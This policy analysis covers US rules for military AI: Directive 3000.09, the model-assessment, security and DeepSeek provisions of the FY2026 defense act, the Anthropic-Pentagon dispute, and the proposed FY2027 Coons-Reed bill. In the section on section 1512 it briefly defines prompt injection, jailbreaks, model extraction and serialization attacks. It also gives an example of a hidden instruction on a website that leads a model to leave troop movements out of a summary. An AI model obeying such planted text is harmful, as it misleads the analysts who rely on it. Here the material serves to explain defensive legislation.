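A flexible rule can come with worked examples or minimum conditions, such as a limit on the age of the commander's information. American allies have not been much more precise. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists Britain's standard as "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

### What Congress asked to know

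For more than a decade Congress left this standard to the Pentagon. When it did legislate on the directive, it asked for information:

- Under section 251 of the fiscal 2024 act, the secretary of defense must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, describing the change and the reasons for it.
- Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, through December 31, 2029.
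- Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires notice to Congress of any waiver under the directive, within 30 days.

The waiver notice fills a gap, because a report on approvals might omit a weapon whose review was waived. None of the three sections gives Congress a vote on a weapon, and Congress receives the notices after the decision.

Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could in theory also waive the senior review. Congress might not hear about such a waiver, because it may not count as one issued under the directive. Emil Michael, who oversees the board, is also one of the three officials who must approve a weapon before formal development.

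In the fiscal 2025 act, Congress stated its own policy on nuclear weapons, that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This is firmer than the directive's "appropriate levels" of human judgment because it identifies a step that a person has to take, but the policy statement has no test or review attached. The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would forbid the military from using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Arms Control Association reported that the bill would also write the directive's human-judgment standard into law.

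### How many weapons have gone through the review?

In 2019 the Pentagon said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review, and that remains the last clear public answer. A Congressional Research Service report from the same year, cited by Human Rights Watch, also found no weapon known to have gone through it. In January 2023 a Pentagon official told advocacy groups that he could not comment "on individual weapons systems". Breaking Defense (2023) asked again the following month and had received no answer by publication.

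There appears to be no public count of reviews since 2019, or of waivers at any time. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials had not confirmed as of March 2026 whether the United States was developing lethal autonomous weapons. The yearly reports to Congress should contain much of this information, but they go to the defense committees.

The zero in 2019 is hard to interpret. The services may not have wanted such weapons yet. They may also have avoided them because of the review, as the officials in Lawfare's account did, or designed weapons to fit an exemption. Only in the last two cases would the review requirement have influenced the services' decisions, even though no review was held. A yearly count of reviews, refusals, exemptions and waivers would help distinguish these explanations without having to identify any weapon.

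### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by September 3) and review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a wider policy on AI in national security.

No revised version had appeared publicly by early December. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because it could have finished a revision without publishing it. If it finished one, section 251 required it to tell the defense committees within 30 days. Until a new text appears, there is no way to know whether the testing rules have changed.

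The order doesn't call for less testing. The update must be consistent with the memorandum's general policy, which calls for "rigorous" testing, evaluation, validation and verification, but also for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. The Pentagon could use that policy to justify either a stricter directive or a looser one.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worried about a looser directive. In a letter to Hegseth on June 12, he asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. His office said he had asked six questions, including how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. He also asked whether adversaries might deliberately cause an accident with such a weapon to turn allies against hosting US forces. He requested answers by June 26.

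Ninety days is a short time to rewrite a policy that the Pentagon took ten years to revise the first time, though a yearly review is sensible for technology that changes this fast. The requirement to test weapons regardless of acquisition route or DOT&E oversight is the most important one to check for in a new version. Without it, a loitering munition on a fast-track program could reach troops with much less test evidence.

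Demand for such weapons is likely to grow. On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a November 30 memo set the command's start date as October 1, 2027. Its mission includes building uncrewed weapons rapidly and at scale. If many of these weapons choose their own targets outside the exempt uses, the reviewers will have far more work than the public record suggests they have ever had.

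## What does the fiscal 2026 act require of the AI models the Pentagon buys?

Directive 3000.09 does not cover a commercial model that summarizes intelligence or drafts plans, because such a model is not a weapon system. The Pentagon's operational test manual also excludes generative AI. The Pentagon is nevertheless buying such models on a large scale. In 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

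Congress addressed part of this gap in the fiscal 2026 act, Public Law 119-60, which became law on December 18, 2025 (White House, *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law*, 2025). The act requires the Pentagon to write a common method for assessing AI models and apply it to its major AI systems by January 2028. Other sections cover security, Chinese AI and planning for more advanced systems. None of them requires a model to pass a test before the Pentagon uses it.

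### What the assessment team has to produce

Section 1533 is the main provision on assurance. It requires the secretary of defense to set up a team from across the department, headed by the CDAO. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), a copy of the text in ETO's AGORA archive of AI laws, lists the other members, who include AI chiefs, information officers and purchasing chiefs from the military services, and the under secretary for research and engineering. The list omits DOT&E, as did the lists in earlier acts. This is odd because the team has to write testing procedures, though the secretary can add DOT&E.

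The team's main product is a "standardized assessment framework", which must include:

- standards for the performance of AI models;
- requirements for documenting how developers built them;
- testing procedures, and time periods for validating models;
- compliance with ethical principles;
- security requirements, including those of FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services;
- procedures for accepting assessments by other federal agencies.

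The performance standards could give the Pentagon its first department-wide passing scores for AI, but the team chooses them. It could require a model to answer 95 percent of questions about a maintenance manual correctly, or it could require "adequate performance for the intended use", which would arguably also satisfy the statute.

Documentation will probably be the hardest part for commercial models. Section 1533 assigns duties to the secretary but does not empower the team to demand a company's training records, so the Pentagon would have to get them by contract. Accepting other agencies' assessments should save work. For example, the Pentagon may not need to repeat an Energy Department test of whether a model leaks sensitive data, provided it is buying the same version for a similar use.

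The team must also write guidelines for evaluating future models and create a process for submitting, reviewing and approving uses of AI. The approval process could matter more than the framework, because an official who approves uses can also refuse them. But Congress did not specify who approves a use or whether approval must come before the use begins.

By January 1, 2027, the secretary must also choose "functional leads", organizations that know a field well enough to set assessment standards for it. A medical command, for example, could set standards for software that summarizes patient records. The CDAO leads on business systems and gives department-wide guidance on commercial models, which is a lot of work for an office whose responsible AI division is so short of staff.

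### Assessment levels set by use

Congress told the team to set assessment levels according to "ultimate use case-based risk". Suppose a travel office uses a language model to answer questions about expense rules, and a military headquarters uses the same model to summarize reports on a suspected missile site. A mistake in the travel office might cost someone a refund, while one at the headquarters might contribute to an attack on the wrong building. For the travel office, a check of 200 typical questions may be enough. The headquarters would need test questions the developer has never seen, deliberate attempts to mislead the model, and trials with real analysts.

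This is a sensible way to allocate limited testing effort, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose model than to the Army's vehicle detector because people can put the model to a new use without changing the software. A planner could paste a list of targets into a chatbot that the Pentagon had assessed only for writing letters. Assessment levels therefore work only if the department also controls, or at least records, what people do with each model.

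### The 500-user threshold

The secretary has to assess only "major" AI systems by January 2028. A system is major if it meets all three of these conditions:

- It is part of, or materially affects, an information system that the government rates as high-impact or whose compromise would have a "serious adverse effect".
- At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
- It supports military operations, training or planning, or functions such as human resources and administration.

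The third condition excludes almost nothing. The first is not very demanding either, since federal security standards use the phrase "serious adverse effect" for moderate-impact systems. But the first condition concerns what would happen if someone compromised the information system, which is a different risk from the AI being wrong.

The 500-user condition is the most likely to exclude dangerous systems. A tool that helps 40 planners rank targets could not count as major, even though one that helps 600 clerks sort personnel files could. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might be available to only a few people.

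The threshold keeps the number of assessments manageable. Only 214 days separate the framework deadline from the assessment deadline. If 100 of the Pentagon's 378 reported AI uses counted as major systems, the department would have to finish about one assessment every two days. A lower threshold would mean more assessments and probably less careful ones. But Congress could have kept the threshold and also required assessments for a few uses, such as targeting, whether or not they met it.

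It is also unclear what counts as one system. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through the Maven Smart System during Operation Epic Fury. Maven should easily reach 500 users if the Pentagon counts everyone who uses it, but some important features may fall short if it counts each feature's users separately.

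Systems used only for research, development, testing or evaluation are exempt until the Pentagon deploys them for operational use. Prototypes change constantly and already go through developmental testing, so formally assessing each one would be wasteful. The risk is that a program office could still call a prototype's use a test after it has arguably become operational, such as when a deployed unit tries out the prototype for six months and acts on its output.

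Section 1533 still partly covers smaller and experimental systems. The team has to write its framework for all AI models the department currently uses, so an office could apply it to the 40 planners' tool, but the office has no deadline for doing so.

### Security rules for the Pentagon and its suppliers

In section 1512, Congress gave the secretary 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI security. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) shows how specific Congress was about threats. They include:

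- serialization attacks, in which someone hides malicious code in the file that stores a model;
- prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model will read;
- jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's restrictions;
- extraction, in which someone copies a model or its data by querying it.

If an analyst uses a language model to summarize foreign websites, an enemy could put text on one of them telling the model to leave out any mention of troop movements. The analyst would get a fluent summary without the most important fact.

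The policy must include standards for testing, auditing and monitoring, but these address only corruption and manipulation, so a model could meet them all and still answer ordinary questions poorly. Congress also asked for a report by August 31, 2026, on gaps in the department's AI security. It must include the risks of AI software that staff use without authorization, which a policy on approved systems could easily miss.

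Section 1513 applies to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). It can therefore cover a cloud provider as well as the company that trained the model. The security framework must protect source code, training data and model weights, which are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards.

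Congress wanted the strictest protection for the most capable systems. At the top level, contractors' security must be similar to that of national security systems, the computer systems the government uses for intelligence and military command. This part of the act fits frontier models best, because a model's value to a thief depends much more on what it can do than on how many Pentagon employees use it.

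Section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or for the contract rules that would follow. The framework must include its own timetable, so the Pentagon in effect sets its own deadlines. The only fixed date was June 16, 2026, when the secretary's status update to the defense committees was due.

The framework is meant to build on the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification program for contractors. On July 13 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of that program, which it had planned to start on November 10, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. The suspension does not cancel the duty in section 1513, but it gives contractors less reason to expect the new rules soon.

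The secretary could also take "other similar action" instead of changing the purchasing rules. That could mean negotiating security terms with each company, which would suit the administration's general approach. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that when the White House announced an executive order and an industry accord on AI in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

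Section 1513 requires procedures for reporting incidents but sets no time limits. According to Vincent, a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with AI contracts of $100 million or more to report incidents such as the theft of model weights within 72 hours. They would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior.

### A ban on DeepSeek

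Section 1532 gave the secretary 30 days, until January 17, 2026, to require the removal from Pentagon systems of AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, its backer High Flyer, or related firms. From the same date, contractors may not use this AI on Pentagon contracts, but they can still use it for other customers.

The mandatory ban is narrower than summaries often suggest. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532*, the secretary only has to "consider" guidance excluding AI from other companies that are in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea or on certain US government lists. If the secretary considers the guidance but doesn't issue it, other Chinese models remain legal under this section. The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, describes a ban that extends to AI from all four countries.

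The ban depends on who made a model and involves no testing, so it is usually easy to apply. But anyone can download DeepSeek's models and train them further, and the section does not address whether an American company's modified version still counts as AI "developed by" DeepSeek.

The secretary can also waive the ban for military operations and "mission critical functions". These grounds are broad, and the section doesn't require the secretary to tell Congress about a waiver, but section 1061 of the same act does require notice of waivers under Directive 3000.09.

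### Sandboxes and the steering committee

Section 1534 required a task force on AI sandboxes by April 1, 2026. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment where people can try out AI without affecting real operations. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1534* (2025), the sandboxes have to suit both beginners and experts, and the task force should speed up the security approvals they need. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* lists them under "Accelerates Safe, Mission-Driven AI Adoption". The CDAO also runs "policy sandboxes", but GAO describes those as interagency exercises that compare uses of AI with existing policy to find gaps.

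Sandboxes can help with assurance, since analysts who have tried to confuse a model will have a better sense of when to distrust it. Basumallik and colleagues note that Congress did not address how a tool moves from a sandbox into real use. A tool also loses its research exemption under section 1533 at that point, so the Pentagon needs a clear record of when the move happens.

The steering committee in section 1535 is meant to address AI "more advanced than any existing" system, including artificial general intelligence (AGI). The section does not define AGI, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs jointly lead the committee. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) lists the committee's duties, which include forecasting AI progress, studying how adversaries might use advanced AI, and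 writing a policy for evaluating it. The committee must also assess whether people can override the AI, and it must propose safeguards that keep "appropriate human decision making", though only "to the extent practical".

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* praises the section for creating a high-level body to monitor and govern such systems. Basumallik and colleagues are more cautious. The committee is required to meet only once every three months, so it might meet three or four times before its report is due on January 31, 2027. It then continues until the end of 2027 with nothing further to deliver.

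### Rules for the intelligence agencies

The intelligence agencies have their own rules in Division F of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025), some of which are broader than section 1533. Under section 6602, the head of each agency must track and evaluate the performance of all AI that the agency buys or builds, including its safety, fairness and lawfulness. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602* (2025) contains no minimum number of users and no exemption for research. The agencies must also receive model contract terms covering rights to technical data, which could make it easier for testers to get the information they need. Agency heads must consider using these terms but don't have to adopt them.

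Section 6603 requires standards for testing AI models "in proportion to risk". Section 1533 doesn't specify what to test, but AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603* shows that Congress wanted benchmarks for common uses such as machine translation and object detection. The object detection benchmarks would cover the Army's vehicle detector if an intelligence agency used it. Section 6603 also requires standards for secure computers on which intelligence agencies can test models before buying them. It sets no deadline and, like section 1533, does not prohibit an agency from buying a model that performs badly.

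Several intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), are part of the Pentagon, so both sets of standards could apply to the same model. It would help if the two groups of officials used the same tests. Section 6601 of the act also directs the NSA to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign governments. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), the NSA may keep that guidance classified.

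### Deadlines and progress by December 2026

| Deadline | Section | Duty | Who has to be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 17, 2026 | 1532 | Order removal of DeepSeek and High Flyer AI | Nobody |
| April 1, 2026 | 1534 | Create sandbox task force | Defense committees, by August 1 |
| April 1, 2026 | 1535 | Create steering committee | Defense committees and the public, in a report by January 31, 2027 |
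| June 1, 2026 | 1533 | Create assessment team | Defense committees, within 30 days of completion |
| June 16, 2026 | 1512 | Issue AI security policy | Armed services committees, in a report by August 31 |
| June 16, 2026 | 1513 | Give update on contractor security | Defense committees |
| December 18, 2026 | 6602 | Identify AI that intelligence agencies can share | Nobody |
| January 1, 2027 | 1533 | Choose functional leads | Defense committees, within 30 days of completion |
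| June 1, 2027 | 1533 | Finish assessment framework | Defense committees, within 30 days of completion |
| January 1, 2028 | 1533 | Assess all major AI systems | Defense committees, within 30 days of completion |
| None | 1513 | Write security framework and contract rules | Not specified |
| None | 6603 | Set testing standards for intelligence agencies | Not specified |

It is unclear how many of its past deadlines the Pentagon met. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign of the steering committee by June 30. About three weeks before the August 31 deadline for the AI security report, the Washington Examiner reported that it was still due, and it is unclear whether Congress received it. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon met its deadlines for the assessment team, the sandbox task force and the security policy. The Pentagon may have done all of this work, because it could meet most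 of these deadlines without publishing anything. The exception is the steering committee's report, because the deputy secretary must publish its unclassified part.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued to buy AI. In May 2026, it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks, according to Vincent. The assessment framework is due more than a year after that announcement.

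### The president's order for rapid onboarding

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, added a second timetable and replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the new text "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

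The president gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to update their purchasing for "the rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". The aim is to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff.

There is more about assurance in the memorandum than this order might suggest. The White House text requires agencies to ensure that all AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with no minimum number of users. It defines reliability as performing as required "without failure". Taken literally, no number of trials could prove that, for the reasons given earlier, so testers will need a more realistic standard. Three of the tasks could also help the assessment team:

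- The NSA's director and the director of national intelligence had until October 3 to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI.
- The same two officials and the secretary of defense had until October 3 to write a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance.
- By September 3, the White House budget office, the president's science adviser and defense officials owed a plan for computing resources that should include an AI test range.

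It is unclear whether officials met these deadlines, and some of the resulting documents may be classified.

The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure no company can materially modify an AI system the agencies depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This should help testers a lot, since they would know when their old results no longer apply. But the requirement could become a burden if companies offer new versions every few weeks and officials have to approve each one.

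The order for rapid onboarding does not legally conflict with the act. Agencies must follow the memorandum in a manner "consistent with applicable law", and section 1533 does not require an assessment before use. Congress also listed "rapid development or procurement" among the purposes of the assessment framework.

The deadlines are in the wrong order, because the fast purchasing process was due about eight months before the assessment framework and 15 months before the first assessments must be finished. The January 2026 strategy memo calls for deploying new models within 30 days of their release. A model that came out in early October could be in use by early November, but the Pentagon would not have to assess it until January 2028. By then its developer will probably have replaced it, perhaps several times. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell whether or how the purchasing review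 would be coordinated with the team's guidelines for future models.

The Pentagon could fix most of this without a new law. The dates in section 1533 are deadlines, so the team could issue interim guidelines now, starting from the test methods the president ordered. That depends on whether the department wants to act early. Lawfare described section 1533 as one of the act's "somewhat cautious provisions" and contrasted it with the department's greater tolerance for risk.

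### Flexible terms or enforceable ones

Congress had good reasons to leave the details to the Pentagon. Fixed scores written into the act would soon have been out of date, as they would have been in the earlier acts. Basumallik and colleagues add that California and New York wrote similar flexibility into their frontier AI laws, and that Congress sometimes gives agencies too little time.

The DeepSeek ban names two companies and sets a 30-day deadline, so violations are fairly easy to identify. But if another Chinese company releases a better model next year, the ban won't cover it unless the defense secretary or Congress acts. A list of required test scores would probably go out of date even faster than a list of companies.

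The opposing argument is that undefined terms and late deadlines leave Congress with little to enforce. For example, section 1533 requires the secretary to brief the defense committees within 30 days of completing each step, but it doesn't require a briefing when a deadline passes with the step incomplete. If the Pentagon never finished the framework, the briefing on it would never fall due. Members of Congress could still ask about a missed deadline, but they would have to notice it themselves.

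Section 1533 also doesn't require the Pentagon to act on the results. If the Pentagon finds that a major system gives wrong answers a third of the time, it has complied with the section and doesn't have to fix the system, stop using it or report the score. The team might require such steps in its framework, but it doesn't have to.

I think Congress was right not to set scores, but that doesn't justify the late dates or the lack of consequences.

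Congress could have set four rules that don't depend on predicting what AI will be able to do: an interim framework within six months, a briefing on every missed deadline, a written explanation whenever the Pentagon keeps using a system that failed its assessment, and a new assessment within 60 days of a major change to a model.

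## What does the fiscal 2027 legislation change, and why?

As of December 8, 2026, the fiscal 2027 legislation was still a bill, so it had not changed any requirements. Its drafts go further on AI than earlier defense acts. In the fiscal 2026 act, Congress told the Pentagon to write its own method for assessing models. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing reviews, testing requirements and bans on certain uses into law. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the proposal to a dispute over who may limit what the military does with a commercial model.

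### Two limits in a contract

Anthropic signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. They later failed to agree on how the military could use the company's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

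One of Anthropic's reasons was that frontier models were not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026. He accepted that the country might come to need such weapons. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said the department had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. If both men meant what they said, the two sides disagreed less about how the military should use Claude in 2026 than about who would make the final decision on later uses.

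The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversary governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

The Pentagon had made two such designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won one case in August, when a San Francisco federal judge ruled that one of the designations was unlawful. The judge held that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon had engaged in "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote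 for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider it a national-security risk to keep building Claude into its systems.

The panel delayed the effect of its decision, and Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review. Unless a later ruling reverses the decision, the Pentagon needs only the one valid designation to keep its restrictions. It has also found other suppliers. In May, it agreed to put AI from eight companies, not including Anthropic, on its classified networks.

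### Vendor, buyer or Congress

The cases concerned the Pentagon's legal powers and did not settle whether anyone should trust Claude to choose a target. Neither contract position includes a measure of reliability either. Anthropic's terms restrict the type of use, so the Army could not use Claude to pick targets for the loitering munition described earlier, even if the model had chosen correctly in 9,999 of 10,000 trials. Under a contract for all lawful purposes, the company could not object even if the model had chosen correctly in only 7,000 of those trials, unless so many mistakes made the use unlawful.

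Letting the vendor decide has some merit. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and has seen it fail for many other customers. A company can also normally refuse to sell its product for uses it considers unsafe. But the vendor doesn't know the mission, the terrain or the classified alternatives, and voters can't remove its executives. A headquarters that plans around a model also needs to know that the vendor won't change the terms halfway through a campaign.

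The Pentagon knows the mission, but it is a weaker judge of AI models because its operational test manual excludes generative AI and its leaders have told staff to field new models within 30 days of release. A buyer's promise to use a model only lawfully provides less safety when the buyer has no settled way to find out how often the model is wrong.

Congress can decide which official must look at the evidence about a model, what evidence that official must have, and whether anyone may skip the process. It can't test the model itself, and it shouldn't try to. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed took roughly this approach.

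### The Coons-Reed bill

Senators Coons and Reed, both Democrats, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* on June 8. The Senate committee's text largely follows their bill, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it into the draft act, according to the Arms Control Association.

The bill opens with a policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". It then gives the secretary of defense five duties that closely follow the wording of the Pentagon's five ethical principles. The main change is to the "equitable" principle, where the bill replaces deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias with deliberate steps to ensure accuracy. The other four principles would become law largely intact, including the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. Writing them into law would protect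 them from Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board, which can waive department policy but not statutes.

The bill covers autonomous weapons and any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops or fields. The bill doesn't define that phrase. Read broadly, it includes software that ranks targets, models that summarize intelligence and chatbots that answer questions about travel expenses.

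#### Risk levels

The secretary would sort every covered system into one of two levels. An autonomous weapon is Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and Level 2 if the risk would be moderate to high. Other AI is Level 2 if its failure would severely affect the mission, or if it uses data protected by federal privacy or health-records law. A tool that sorts soldiers' medical appointments would therefore be Level 2 even if its mistakes were trivial.

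The bill calls these "levels of human judgment", which is misleading because they measure risk. It doesn't specify how much human involvement either level requires, and its review requirements are the same for Level 1 and Level 2 weapons. The only extra duty it attaches to Level 2 is a privacy assessment, which applies to AI capabilities and not to weapons. However, test plans must reflect the possible consequences of a mistake, so a sensible reviewer would still require more demanding tests for a missile than for a scheduling tool.

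#### Two reviews and a three-year approval

Most of what the reviewers would check comes from Directive 3000.09, including limits on time and area, risks to anything that is not a target, and legal review. The legislation would change who does the checking, when it happens and how long it continues.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Coons-Reed bill |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Three officials, before formal development | Under secretary for research and engineering, before prototyping or formal development |
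| Second review | Three officials, before fielding | Same under secretary, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, before fielding |
| Length of approval | Until a substantial change | Three years |
| Operational testing | Services run the tests; DOT&E oversees listed programs | DOT&E is responsible for every covered system |
| General waiver | Deputy secretary, for urgent military need | None |
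| Exempt defensive weapons | Must still go through testing | Outside the bill's testing duties |

Moving the first review ahead of prototyping would catch bad designs sooner, but it suits missiles better than software. Two engineers can build a prototype language-model tool in an afternoon, so an under secretary can't sensibly verify each one first. The Pentagon would probably respond by interpreting "prototyping" narrowly.

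The bill would also require fewer approvals than the directive does. The under secretaries for policy and acquisition would have no vote, and the vice chairman would only have to be consulted. The remaining reviewer would be Emil Michael's office, which also runs the board for removing barriers to AI. The bill wouldn't repeal the directive, so the three-official rule could continue as policy, but the Pentagon could drop it without violating the law.

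The second review has a less visible weakness. Under the directive, the officials must see results from realistic tests before troops get a weapon. The bill's list of things to verify before fielding includes controls, training, safety features, legal review and monitoring, but not test results. Testing has its own subsection, but it does not require DOT&E's agreement before fielding.

Each approval would last three years and would also cover any "substantially similar variant" of the approved system. Approvals under the directive have no expiry date, so the limit is an improvement for weapons that change slowly, but three years is a long time for AI. If the Army retrained its vehicle detector every month, one approval could cover 36 versions, provided each counted as substantially similar. A frontier model approved in January 2027 would probably have several successors before its approval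 expired.

Older systems would also have to go through the process, including those that passed or skipped the directive's review. If all 378 AI uses the Pentagon had reported by February 2026 needed a new approval every three years, Michael's office would have to complete 126 reviews a year, or about one every two working days. At that pace, the reviews would soon consist of checking forms.

#### Testing duties

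DOT&E would have to ensure that each covered system works "as anticipated" in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The duty would apply whatever route the Pentagon used to buy the system and whether or not the system is on DOT&E's oversight list. Such a duty would close the gap GAO found in middle-tier programs.

The bill lists twelve things for DOT&E to ensure. Testers must look for unanticipated behavior, run repeated cyber tests, confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the system with new data, and check that trained operators understand the controls. Programs must collect data after the first operational tests and retest when something changes. The bill also brings back the 2012 directive's testing of each new "operating state", such as a search mode, but, as in the 2023 version, this testing happens "as directed by" the director.

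Today DOT&E only oversees tests. Being responsible for the results would be a much bigger job for an office with 30 authorized civilian positions and a proposed budget cut. Those 378 AI uses would come to about 13 per position, on top of the ships, aircraft and missiles already on the list. Without more staff, DOT&E could meet the duty only by relying on tests that the services run on their own systems, which an independent tester is meant to avoid.

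Like earlier acts, the legislation sets no passing score. A system must be "sufficiently robust to minimize failures", and the Pentagon would decide what that means.

#### Exceptions

Several of the bill's exceptions resemble those in the directive but have a different effect. The directive exempts supervised weapons that stop sudden or massed attacks only if they are defending a base or a crewed vehicle. The bill drops that condition, so a supervised weapon that shoots down incoming missiles would be exempt wherever it was and whatever it was protecting.

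Another exception covers autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". This makes sense in the directive, which covers only weapons, but the bill also covers other AI, so a program office could argue that the exception exempts every chatbot and planning tool. However, the bill introduces the exceptions as categories of autonomous weapons, which suggests that these tools are not exempt. Unless a sentence is added to resolve the contradiction, a court or a Pentagon lawyer would have to choose between the two passages.

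The most original exception covers weapons that no human continuously monitors. After a review, the secretary could field such a weapon if it was safer and more reliable for its intended use than supervised alternatives and no congressional defense committee objected within 30 days.

Requiring a comparison is a good idea because a human supervisor doesn't automatically make a weapon safer. But showing a difference in safety is expensive. Suppose the supervised munition hits the wrong target in 2 of 100 attacks and the unsupervised one in 1 of 100. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the Army would need about 2,300 trials of each. It would have to run most of them in simulation, which doesn't reproduce a tired operator's performance well.

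The committees' power to object would give Congress a say over an individual weapon, which none of the notice requirements in earlier acts did. That power might not survive a court challenge, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't reserve this kind of veto over executive decisions. A president would therefore probably treat an objection as advice.

#### Prohibited uses

Unless another statute allows it, the secretary could not use AI or autonomy:

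- to decide to launch a nuclear weapon;
- to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without a warrant, "except for activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law";
- to apply lethal force through autonomous weapons without appropriate levels of human judgment.

Two of these address the same issues as Anthropic's contract limits but are much looser. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance even where it was legal. The bill's ban exempts any lawful activity, so it mostly prohibits what is already illegal. If no statute or constitutional rule stops the military from analyzing location records it bought from a data broker, the bill probably wouldn't either.

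Anthropic wanted no use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The bill would permit such weapons whenever the level of human judgment is "appropriate", which is the directive's existing standard. The Pentagon could therefore go on building autonomous weapons under the committee's version, although *Bloomberg Law*'s headline calls it a proposed ban on "AI killer robots". The nuclear ban is firmer because it identifies a decision that AI may not make.

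### What the committee added, and the rival bills

The committee also took substantial portions of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). This probably improved the text, since Coons and Reed had left "appropriate" undefined. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's version requires that operators receive enough data to monitor a system and be able to supervise it, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it fails.

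Systems would also have to record how they selected targets. Under Kelly's bill, these records must be good enough for investigators to judge afterwards whether an attack met the rules. For the loitering munition, a useful record would contain the image, the detector's confidence score, the threshold for attack, the commander's limits, and anything the operator did. Investigators could then see that the munition attacked a harvester because the detector scored it at 0.93 and the threshold was 0.90, but they still wouldn't know why the detector gave it that score. Kelly's bill would require records of "decision logic", which nobody can yet fully supply for a neural network.

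The version printed by the U.S. Congress also requires regular checks of operators' skill at identifying targets by hand. An operator who has relied on a detector for two years may no longer be able to tell when it is wrong, and an override button would then be of little use. The Senate committee adopted a related proposal by Kelly and Republican Senator Tom Cotton that would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects essential combat skills.

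The committee widened the nuclear ban to cover decisions to detonate a weapon as well as decisions to launch one. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wanted to ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not go that far. Her proposal would have been a bigger change because a model that recommended targets could influence a nuclear strike without making the decision to launch.

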